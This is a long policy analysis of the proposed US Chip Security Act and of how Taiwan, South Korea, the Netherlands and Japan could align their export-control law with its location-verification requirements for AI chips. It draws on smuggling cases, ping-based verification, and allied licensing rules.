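# Harmonizing on-chip security requirements among allied chip-producing states

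## On-chip security rules and the countries that make AI chips

An on-chip security rule requires an advanced computer chip to include a hardware or software feature that helps show whether the chip is still where its seller had permission to send it. The United States is considering a bill, the Chip Security Act, that would impose such a rule on the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. American companies design most of those chips, but none can make one alone. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan each control steps in production that the United States cannot easily replace. Harmonizing on-chip security requirements means giving the five states' rules the same practical effect. The term "allied" is used loosely here, since the United States has no defence treaty with Taiwan.

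An ordinary processor handles a few streams of instructions very quickly and can do almost any task. AI chips, also called accelerators, give up that flexibility for thousands of small arithmetic units that all work at once. This suits AI because training or running a model consists mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia, a Californian company, sells the most widely used accelerators. Analysts often measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", with one Nvidia H100 as the unit, so a faster chip such as the newer B200 counts as more than one.

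### From design to data centre

Nvidia's engineers design the B200, an AI chip, in the United States, using software that comes mostly from American firms such as Synopsys and Cadence. Nvidia owns no factory to make the chip, so it sends the design files to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC made over nine-tenths of the world's advanced chips in 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The company has since opened a plant in Arizona, but its production is still centred in Taiwan.

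TSMC's factories depend on machines from other countries. The hardest step is lithography, in which light projects the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, one layer after another. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that makes the latest EUV machines, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. Another machine coats the wafer with resist, a light-sensitive chemical, before each exposure and develops it afterwards. Tokyo Electron of Japan leads the market for those machines, and Japanese chemical firms make most of the resist and a large share of the blank wafers. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research supply many of the machines that deposit and etch the layers.

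South Korea supplies high-bandwidth memory, which consists of thin memory chips stacked vertically and placed right beside the processor. Each accelerator needs this memory because its arithmetic units would sit idle most of the time if data reached them at ordinary speeds. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung are the main makers, and the American firm Micron is the only other large one.

In Taiwan, TSMC then mounts the processor and memory stacks on a shared base with very dense wiring between them, a step called advanced packaging. A server manufacturer builds the finished accelerators into machines, which go to a data centre, often through a distributor and a reseller. CSIS cites an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the chip reaches its buyer.

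The five states therefore have quite different kinds of control. Taiwan ships finished accelerators, while South Korea ships a component that goes inside them. The Netherlands and Japan mostly sell machines and materials to factories, and ASML does not see where a chip goes after one of its machines has printed it. A Dutch rule about the location of accelerators would catch few chips on their way out of the factory, but the Netherlands can withhold the machines. Grouping these five states is also slightly artificial, since CSIS counts Germany among the countries with a chokepoint in this supply chain.

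### Export controls and how chips escape them

An export control is a law that makes a seller ask the government before sending certain goods abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, oversees exports of civilian and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). It keeps a control list that describes each item and gives it a code, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for the computers that contain them. An exporter of a listed item may need a licence, which BIS grants or refuses based on the destination, the end user (the person or company that will ultimately receive the item) and the end use. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names companies and institutions that nobody may supply without a licence.

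For some goods and destinations, BIS applies a presumption of denial, which means it refuses a licence unless the applicant shows why the case is an exception. It judges other applications on their merits. The policy for a single country can differ from chip to chip. According to ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), the US government made it possible in January 2026 for certain Chinese buyers to get Nvidia's H200 under licence, but kept the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, off limits. The paper supports the bill. ASF, the American Security Fund, is an advocacy group, and GeoComply sells location technology.

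US law also covers re-export, the shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, because controls that applied only to the first border crossing would be easy to evade. Under the foreign direct product rule, it also covers many goods made in foreign factories. Sending a chip from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China can therefore violate US law even if the chip has never been in the United States.

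Diversion is the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that its authorization does not allow. *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Emily Tavenner's interview with the researcher Jacob Feldgoise, identifies two features of the trade that help smugglers. American law enforcement finds it harder to spot or stop diversion when the factories are abroad, and every sale between the designer and the final user is another chance for a chip to be diverted.

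In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. The company is not a defendant. One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). According to the indictment, Sun helped stage dummy servers in December 2025 and made false statements to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect the real ones, which were already in China. The charges against the other two, a co-founder of the company and a sales manager in its Taiwan office, were still allegations when Sun pleaded guilty. The sales manager, a citizen of Taiwan, was a fugitive when prosecutors unsealed the indictment, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged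 with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

In another case, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, on October 1, 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). No court has ruled on the charges.

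Some of the largest suspected losses began with chips that were shipped openly. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips that its suppliers could ship without a licence because on paper it was Singaporean. McGuire argues in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Nvidia may have ignored signs that Megaspeed was a Chinese shell company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026 that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and did not say how many it had received. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that in 2025 Huang denied there was any evidence of diversion. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

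*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, gives the most careful public estimate of AI chip smuggling into China. Its central estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch used two methods. In the first, it took a database of alleged diversions totaling almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounted it for false or overstated claims, and then scaled it up for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. In the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in the Chinese grey market by the volume each handles, which gave about 700,000.

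The agreement between the two is somewhat reassuring, but much depends on a guess about what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch used a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10 to 80 percent. The figures for individual cases are also uncertain. Of the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro indictment, prosecutors explicitly traced only $510 million worth of servers to China, though other passages imply that more than half arrived. An earlier projection by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk was 452,000 H100-equivalents, well within Epoch's range. There is no serious doubt that large-scale diversion occurs, but its size is uncertain by a factor of about five.

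### How a location check works

BIS looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to buyers abroad. Location verification would add a direct check of whether a chip is in the place its export authorization names. Satellite positioning is poorly suited to this check. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that data centre walls often block the signals and that GPS is not secure enough against false readings. Most proposals instead use the travel time of a message, a method called ping-based location verification.

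1. The chip holds a secret key in an isolated security module. No other chip has the same key.
2. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a message and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the message with its key and sends the reply back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip answered.
5. The server turns the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

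The last step is simple arithmetic. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space, which is about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its message. The signal has gone out and back, so the one-way trip took at most 5 milliseconds:

maximum distance = (200 km per ms × 10 ms) ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is somewhere within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, that circle covers all of peninsular Malaysia and much of Indonesia, but not the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least about 26 milliseconds. Each landmark server in another city adds a circle, and the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

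A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is near, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away, because cables take detours, networks get congested and the chip needs time to compute a signature. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the radius. A chip that is still in Malaysia but has a bad connection might take 30 milliseconds to answer, giving a circle that reaches 3,000 kilometres and includes southern China. This would not show that the chip had moved, only that the check could not rule it out. ASF and GeoComply stress that delay can never make a chip look closer than it is. That is physically true of the signal, but it holds for the chip only as long as the key stays secret and the software around it stays sound, which depends on engineering.

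The location precision is also modest. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary supporting the bill, says chips can be located to the level of a country without hardware changes, and mentions a demonstration on H100s. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it may not be enough to tell one permitted country from its neighbour where borders lie close together, as they do around Singapore.

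Location verification also has gaps unrelated to timing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that the method is of little use during shipping and storage, because a chip has to be powered on and connected to respond. A chip's location also doesn't identify its user. A Chinese company can rent time on accelerators in Malaysia without moving them, and a shell company that keeps its chips in the declared data centre would pass every location check.

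### Pings against inspectors

The fullest assessment so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in September 2026. They compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria.

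Inspections and on-chip checks are poor substitutes for each other. An inspector can look at a building, read serial numbers and ask who is renting the machines. But Sun's dummy servers were built to fool inspectors, and a visit shows only what is there that day. ASF and GeoComply cite a report by the news site The Information that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used chips that had passed inspection in data centres outside China before someone dismantled them and shipped them there. An hourly on-chip check would at least show when such chips stopped responding.

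Cost also favors pings. The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The result is striking, though it is only as good as the range of assumptions behind it. The researchers recommend a central ping system, with inspectors following up the leads it produces. Under their proposal, companies would choose their own method at first, and BIS would settle on a requirement after a period of testing. One body would be responsible for knowing where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales.

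Estimates of the cost of location verification differ. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggested that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Transformer reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. That would exceed the first estimate in a single year, unless existing cloud servers can do the work, as they did in the H100 demonstration. All of these sums are small compared with the $2.5 billion of hardware in a single indictment, so the cost of servers is probably not the main obstacle.

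The CSET researchers are much less optimistic about the benefits than the bill's supporters. They expect location checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to stop it. They also write that the shortcomings are significant enough to limit the net value of location checks and have received too little attention. Given these shortcomings and the limits above, location verification would be useful for detecting one kind of evasion, the physical removal of chips from a declared site. Enforcement would still depend on licensing officers, customs services and prosecutors, many of them outside the United States.

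### One rule, five states

In *Covert Compute*, a study for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) traces restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and Southeast Asian ports, and finds that buyers exploit differences in rules and enforcement between jurisdictions. An American rule on chip security would join this uneven set of national rules. American companies would have to meet it, but their chips would still be made in Taiwan, using Korean memory and Dutch and Japanese machines, and other governments license what those industries export. After the first controls of October 2022, a US official, speaking about bans on sales, told Reuters that unilateral measures "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". This is less obviously true of a security feature inside the chip, since a designer in California can put the feature into every chip it sells,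 wherever the factory is. Do Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan need to adopt the rule that the United States is proposing, and if so, how could the five states come to share it?

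## What the proposed US Chip Security Act would require abroad

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025, with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, as co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas leads the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill. Later drafts have mostly given chip companies more time and more ways to comply, but a few changes have extended the bill's reach over companies abroad.

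### How the bill changed

The original text of Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before anyone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. The text included no exemptions or waiver. It also required Commerce to study workload verification (checking what kind of computation a chip is doing) and ways to change how illegally obtained chips work.

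By mid-July 2025, drafters in the House had softened the bill. Their redline, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year, dropped workload verification and the altering of stolen chips from the study, let inspections or company certifications count as well as pings, and added several exemptions. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft from August, would add nearly the same text to the previous year's defence bill. That draft gave Commerce two years to carry out one assessment but only one year to report its results, and it included a bracketed question beside the clause on tracking records: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

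The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill on March 26, 2026, by a vote of 42–0 according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*, or by voice vote according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The 2025 texts required a mechanism to check where a chip was. Under the revised text, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the mechanism must instead reliably show whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". An accelerator licensed for Malaysia that turned up in Japan would fail the 2025 test but might well pass the 2026 one.

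Huizenga revised the text again for the fiscal 2027 defence bill, in an amendment dated June 28, 2026 (Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). It defines a destination of concern as a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary of Commerce names. The committee's version applied "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June version applies only to the extent consistent with recommendations that Commerce must first send to Congress. Commerce could therefore limit the requirements by recommending little.

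| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What a mechanism must show | Where the chip is | Where the chip is | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern |
| Methods named | None beyond "location verification" | Inspections, certifications by US firms, pings, others Commerce accepts | The same, with attestations from other firms Commerce finds reliable |
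| Who must supply data for the record | Holders of export authorizations | Holders of export authorizations | Anyone involved in design, manufacture, sale, distribution or export |
| Foreign direct product rule | No clause | Express authority | No express clause |
| Waiver | None | Seven days' notice to Congress | 30 days' notice to Congress |

### Which chips, and what counts as proof

The June amendment covers AI chips and the computers that contain them, products under some related control-list codes, and anything "functionally equivalent or substantially similar". It applies only to products designed or marketed for data centres, and excludes ordinary central processors and network switch chips.

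The duty would arise when a chip crosses a border or is transferred within a foreign country. The American rule would therefore apply if one Dutch company sold a rack of accelerators to another. It would seem not to cover the large stock of accelerators already installed abroad, as long as they stay with the same user.

A company could satisfy the rule in four ways, depending on what Commerce chose to accept:

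- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for
- pings through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- any other mechanism, or combination, that Commerce judges able to show with "significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern

The Chip Security Act began as a tracking bill, but because it now joins these options with "or", it could produce a rule that never requires a chip to respond to a ping. This complicates any plan for allies to match it, because they would not know until Commerce published its regulations whether they were adopting a technical standard for chips or a paperwork duty for data centres.

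Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, points out that the "periodic" visits in the inspection option could be announced in advance, which would let a company move incriminating hardware beforehand. The objection seems right, especially given the report about DeepSeek's inspected chips. Commerce could fix this by requiring surprise visits in its rule.

Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long. If the president signed the June text at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress its recommendations by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September and issue a final rule by the end of that year. An assessment of tougher mechanisms would be due by the end of 2028, and Commerce would then have up to two years to require them. Rehman notes that Commerce could act before these deadlines. The May 2025 bill required Commerce to impose any further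 mechanism it found appropriate, whereas the June text only permits this.

### A record of each chip and its user

All versions of the Act from 2025 on would let Commerce keep a record of covered chips, including each chip's location and current end user. Commerce could also verify a chip's ownership and location abroad in any way it considered appropriate. Both powers are optional, so a future administration could leave them unused.

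The 2025 versions of the bill let Commerce demand data for its record of chips only from companies that held an export authorization. Huizenga's June amendment extends this to anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export. This includes TSMC and probably also the Taiwanese firms that assemble servers and the foreign companies that guard data centres.

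The final rule may also require companies to report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is outside destinations of concern, once they have had reasonable time to repair the fault. The May 2025 bill required a report only when a company had "credible information" of diversion or tampering. Under the newer wording, a company could have to report a data centre in Malaysia because of a slow connection, without any sign of wrongdoing.

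The bill does not give allied governments access to the record or require Commerce to tell them when a chip on their territory stops responding. A Japanese or Dutch customs service would presumably want that information before it helped enforce the rule.

### The clauses that matter to other governments

The June text lets Commerce require different mechanisms in different regions and from different parties, which none of the 2025 texts did. For example, Commerce could accept a yearly attestation from a data centre in the Netherlands but require pings in Malaysia. It would base the choice on US national security interests, foreign policy objectives and its own view of the risk of diversion. These criteria do not include an ally's own chip rules, although good enforcement might lower the risk that Commerce assigns to a country. Allies therefore have some reason to adopt similar rules, but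 the text does not promise them lighter treatment if they do.

Some countries have data-localization laws, which require companies to keep certain data inside the country, and many have privacy laws that restrict what companies can send abroad. Location checks could conflict with both, because a chip's ping may go to a server in another country and the record would name end users. Commerce's proposed regulations would have to explain how the rule works in such countries and provide flexibility where local law calls for a different approach. Allied governments could use this provision to seek accommodations, but it doesn't exempt anyone.

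The July 2025 draft accepted attestations only from companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries. Huizenga's June amendment adds any entity that Commerce finds reliable, which looks like a concession to foreign operators. But the attached condition still refers to an American company or its subsidiary having continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Read literally, this means a trusted Japanese cloud company could sign an attestation only for chips that an American company controls. The drafters may not have intended this, and Commerce might read the clause more generously. As written, the clause favours American cloud companies over local competitors in allied markets, since signing a statement is likely to be cheaper than running pings or hosting inspectors.

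A company that only fabricates chips, without designing them, would not have to fit them with security mechanisms, so that requirement would fall on Nvidia rather than TSMC. The July 2025 draft exempted such companies from "any requirements" of the Act, but the June text exempts them only from the requirements for mechanisms. TSMC would probably still have to answer requests for the record.

The June text does not direct Commerce to apply the rule to chips inside the United States, so an accelerator in Osaka would need a security mechanism that the same model in Ohio would not. That makes sense for an export control, but foreign buyers may find it hard to accept a requirement that American buyers don't face.

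The bill does not direct Commerce to require kill switches (which would let someone disable a chip remotely), geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area), or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. But it does not forbid these requirements either, and another clause preserves all of Commerce's existing enforcement powers, so the bill offers limited reassurance to foreign governments that fear remote shutdown. The cybersecurity language has also become slightly looser. The 2025 drafts disclaimed mechanisms that "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, while the June text disclaims those that "meaningfully undermine" it.

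The June text does not require negotiation with any allied government. Commerce must consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, other federal agencies, the public and stakeholders, including companies in the chip supply chain. ASML or TSMC could therefore take part, and the State Department could pass on foreign governments' views, but the Dutch and Taiwanese governments have no formal role. The 2025 texts opened with a non-binding statement that chip security would help allies guard their hardware and could lead to "streamlined and larger shipments" for partners, but the June text has no such statement. It uses the word "allied" once, in a clause ordering a study of how China's missile forces exploit American and allied technology.

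The bill keeps a small part of the offer by requiring Commerce's report to Congress to include any recommendations for loosening export controls on chips with security mechanisms. Looser controls could become the bill's main attraction for foreign buyers, but Commerce would be free to recommend nothing.

### Foreign competitors and the waiver

A security rule that applied only to American chips could push customers towards foreign ones. Drafts since July 2025 have therefore required the Commerce Department to assess each year how well foreign AI chips compete with American ones.

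The July 2025 U.S. House draft of the Act expressly authorized the Commerce Department to issue a foreign direct product rule covering foreign-made accelerators. Commerce could use the rule to prevent diversion, but also to "ensure global competitiveness" of American products. The second purpose is commercial, since rival chips would have to meet the same requirements as American ones. Commerce could waive the Act's requirements only after issuing such a rule and finding it insufficient.

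The June 2026 text has no express authority of this kind, but the change may matter less than it seems. To grant a waiver, Commerce must find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that using "any and all authorities" under the main export control statute has not dealt with the foreign chips. Those authorities include the foreign direct product rules that Commerce already issues. The waiver clause thus still steers Commerce towards extending its jurisdiction before relaxing the rule, and it does not require the United States to ask other governments to adopt a similar rule.

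Whether the bill's requirements last could therefore depend on what allies do. If South Korean or Japanese companies sold large numbers of accelerators without security mechanisms, Commerce would have grounds to begin the process that could lead to a waiver. Matching rules in South Korea and Japan would remove those grounds, but sales of Chinese accelerators could have the same effect.

### The argument in Washington

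Supporters mostly argue from smuggling cases. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), "If we're going to export advanced AI chips, we need confidence" about where they end up. Huizenga added that the bill follows recommendations in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and drew on technical help from the administration and comments from industry. Bloomberg Government reported that the Super Micro indictment a week earlier had given the bill new urgency. The day before the vote, prosecutors announced another case, an alleged plot to send China 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million. The Washington Examiner's editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* cited that case in support of the bill. The cases show that smugglers are active, but not how many a given mechanism would catch.

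The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives had privately assured him the company could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this."

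Foster is a sponsor of the bill, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Still, the account is believable. Researchers have already demonstrated country-level checks on H100s, and in December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. The trade group's objection is also hard to apply to a bill that accepts inspections and attestations, since companies have done both for decades. The assurance that "we can do this" leaves open the harder question of whether pings would still be reliable if a smuggler tampered with the software.

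According to Newsroom America, Foster also plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. That would be much closer to a kill switch than anything in the Chip Security Act, so allied governments deciding whether to match the current bill may reasonably ask what further requirements might follow.

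In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost the government only $12 million over 2026–2031. That would pay for ten more BIS employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, who would write the regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate has no separate item for landmark servers or foreign inspections, so either companies would pay for them or the figure is too low.

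CBO also found that the bill's mandates would cost private companies less than the legal threshold of $214 million a year. That estimate covers only the duty to supply information. CBO does not count new licence conditions as mandates, because companies have no right to an export licence, so the estimate excludes the cost of the mechanisms themselves. CBO expects the bill to lead Commerce to deny more export licences, which would directly affect buyers abroad.

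### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act has not become law on its own, and its sponsors are trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. In July 2026 the Senate's package of agreed changes to that bill was due to include it, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of the most advanced chips to China for 18 months, and the MATCH Act concerns allies' sales of chipmaking equipment. At the time the administration had taken no public position on the three bills.

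The House passed its own defence bill on July 22 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). The two chambers then had to agree on a common text. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills, and Scott's was the last approval needed.

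As of December 4, 2026, the Chip Security Act was on course to be part of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, but leaders had not released the final text. Negotiators could still change the clauses on regional variation, attestations or the waiver. Both chambers would then have to pass the bill and send it to President Trump.

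## Four meanings of harmonization and what each ally's law allows

If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, the other four chip-producing states could harmonize in four ways. They could copy the American rule, write different rules and treat them as equal, share the testing but keep separate rules, or let the American rule apply on their territory. The choice determines which government writes the requirement, which checks it and which punishes a breach.

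### One sale under four arrangements

Suppose Nvidia designs an accelerator in California. TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan and mounts memory from South Korea beside it. A data centre in the Netherlands buys the accelerator, uses it for two years and then sells it to a company in Malaysia.

With identical rules, the five governments agree on one text and each enacts it in its own law. Suppose the text forbids the export of any accelerator that cannot answer pings. Taiwanese officials check the chip before it leaves for the Netherlands, and Dutch officials check it again before the data centre resells it. If the data centre ships a chip with the feature disabled, Dutch prosecutors bring the case. South Korea has the same rule but almost nothing to apply it to, because a stack of memory cannot report where it is. To use its leverage, South Korea would need a different rule, such as one letting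 memory makers supply only companies whose accelerators have the feature.

States can also keep different rules and accept each other's as equivalent. The Dutch government might prefer surprise inspections and a register of serial numbers to pings. It would write that rule, its inspectors would visit the data centre, and Dutch courts would punish a breach. The United States would decide only whether the Dutch rule works as well as its own. If so, it would stop requiring pings from chips in the Netherlands, though it could reinstate the requirement later. The resale is harder to handle, because Dutch inspectors cannot enter a Malaysian data centre without permission. The United States might accept inspections for chips that stay in the Netherlands and require pings once they leave. The June 2026 text of the bill would allow this split, since it lets Commerce require different mechanisms in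 different regions.

Mutual recognition of test results is a much smaller step. A Taiwanese laboratory might test whether an attacker can extract the secret key from a particular model of accelerator, and Dutch and American officials would accept its certificate without repeating the test. Each government would still set its own requirement and punish breaches of it, so the United States could demand a ping every hour and the Netherlands one a month. The certificate would show that the key is hard to extract from that model, but somebody would still have to check where each chip was.

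Finally, one state can apply its rule to everyone. Congress and BIS write the requirement, and it applies to the accelerator as it moves from Taiwan to the Netherlands and on to Malaysia. The Dutch data centre needs an American licence to resell it, even if Dutch law does not require one. BIS checks the pings, and a company that breaks the rule can be prosecuted in the United States or placed on the Entity List. The other four governments do not have to pass any law, but BIS would still want their help because American officers cannot search a Dutch data centre without Dutch permission.

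US chip controls already work much like this last arrangement. Equivalence looks like the best fit for five states that export such different things, but it requires the most trust, since each state must rely on the others' inspectors and courts.

### Listing, licence conditions and product requirements

Unless the allies leave everything to the United States, they have to use their own laws. A government could take three legal steps, which are easy to confuse.

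- Listing a chip means that an exporter needs a licence to send it abroad. It requires nothing of the chip itself.
- A licence condition is a term that the exporter accepts in return for permission. The Dutch government could allow the sale to Malaysia provided that the accelerator keeps answering pings, and could leave the condition out of a licence for Japan.
- A product requirement applies to every chip on the market, including those that never leave the country. The Dutch data centre could not buy an accelerator without the feature in the first place.

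A government cannot attach a condition to a licence that nobody needs, so it normally has to list a product before it can set a licence condition. A product requirement does not depend on a licence, but export-control law is the wrong law for imposing one because it mostly applies when goods cross a border. To require the feature in every accelerator in the Netherlands, the Dutch government or the EU would need another kind of law, such as one on product safety or cybersecurity.

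The Chip Security Act falls between a licence condition and a product requirement. It would cover all exports of the specified chips without BIS having to write a condition into each licence, but apparently not chips that stay in the United States. An ally could therefore come close to the American rule by listing accelerators as controlled exports and putting the same condition in every licence.

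### Controls outside the multilateral lists

Most allied export controls come from lists that four international groups have agreed on unanimously. The relevant group for chips is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members include Russia. CSIS's 2025 survey of allied export-control laws found that allies can also control items Wassenaar doesn't list, and that all four allies surveyed could require licences for advanced AI chips. Without that power, Russia could in effect veto any Dutch or Japanese rule on AI chips.

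| | Main export-control law | Power to go beyond the multilateral lists | Use for chip technology, as of March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EU Regulation 2021/821; Strategic Goods Decree (2008) | Article 9 of the EU regulation | Chipmaking machines, from 2023 |
| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act (1949) | Article 48 | Chipmaking machines, from 2023 |
| South Korea | Foreign Trade Act (1987) | Article 19, since August 2024, apparently only alongside other states | None |
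| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act (1993) | Article 13, the basis of its own control lists | Chipmaking machines bound for China |

#### The Netherlands and the EU

The Dutch decree has no general list of its own and uses Annex I, the common EU list. Article 9 of the EU regulation lets a member state require a licence for an unlisted item "for reasons of public security". The adopted text, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616*, requires the government to notify the Commission and the other member states and give its reasons, but not to get their consent. The Netherlands cited Article 9 when it began to require licences for more chipmaking machines in 2023.

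For AI chips the Dutch no longer need Article 9. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), in force since November 15, 2025, added them to Annex I under the code 3A501. The entry covers any chip with a "total processing performance" of 6,000 or more, which is roughly the chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

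A chip that performs 750 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers just reaches the threshold, since 750 × 8 = 6,000. Nvidia's H100 performs nearly 2,000 trillion, for a score of almost 16,000. The regulation also gives 300 trillion operations on 16-bit numbers as an example that reaches 6,000, but the product is only 4,800. This looks like a mistake, and 4,800 is also the main threshold that the United States adopted in October 2023. Nvidia's older A100 scores about 5,000, which is above the American threshold and below the European one, so even two lists with the same purpose can treat a chip differently.

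The EU reached this result without Wassenaar's agreement. The Commission may change Annex I only to match commitments that member states have accepted in international regimes or treaties. In May 2025 all the member states told the Commission that they had accepted commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The University of Liège (2025) describes these as items on which the regimes could not reach unanimity but which EU states endorsed. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the EU list had never included such items before. CSIS had reported in March 2025 that the EU lacked the power to adopt uniform controls of its own, but the member states got around this limit by acting unanimously. The EU updates the list regularly, and AEB's *Check your material master* gives November 20, 2026 as the start date of a newer version, so the threshold may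 have changed.

The Dutch data centre in the example would therefore need both a Dutch and an American licence to sell its accelerator to Malaysia. The articles on granting licences do not mention technical conditions such as location verification, but several of them suggest that a Dutch licence could require it. The regulation refers to "the terms and conditions of the authorisations", requires governments to weigh the risk of diversion, and allows them to modify or revoke a licence they have granted. It also allows them to set reporting requirements for licences that cover many shipments. A government that may refuse a sale because the chip could be diverted can presumably also approve it on condition that the seller keeps track of the chip. Dutch policy suits this approach, since officials judge each application by the product, its use, the end user and the destination.

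An individual EU licence normally lasts no more than two years, but a buyer may run an accelerator for longer, so the condition would have to state that the duty continues after the licence expires. The condition would also bind the Dutch seller, which would no longer have the chip, so the seller would need a contract requiring the Malaysian buyer to keep the accelerator connected and responding.

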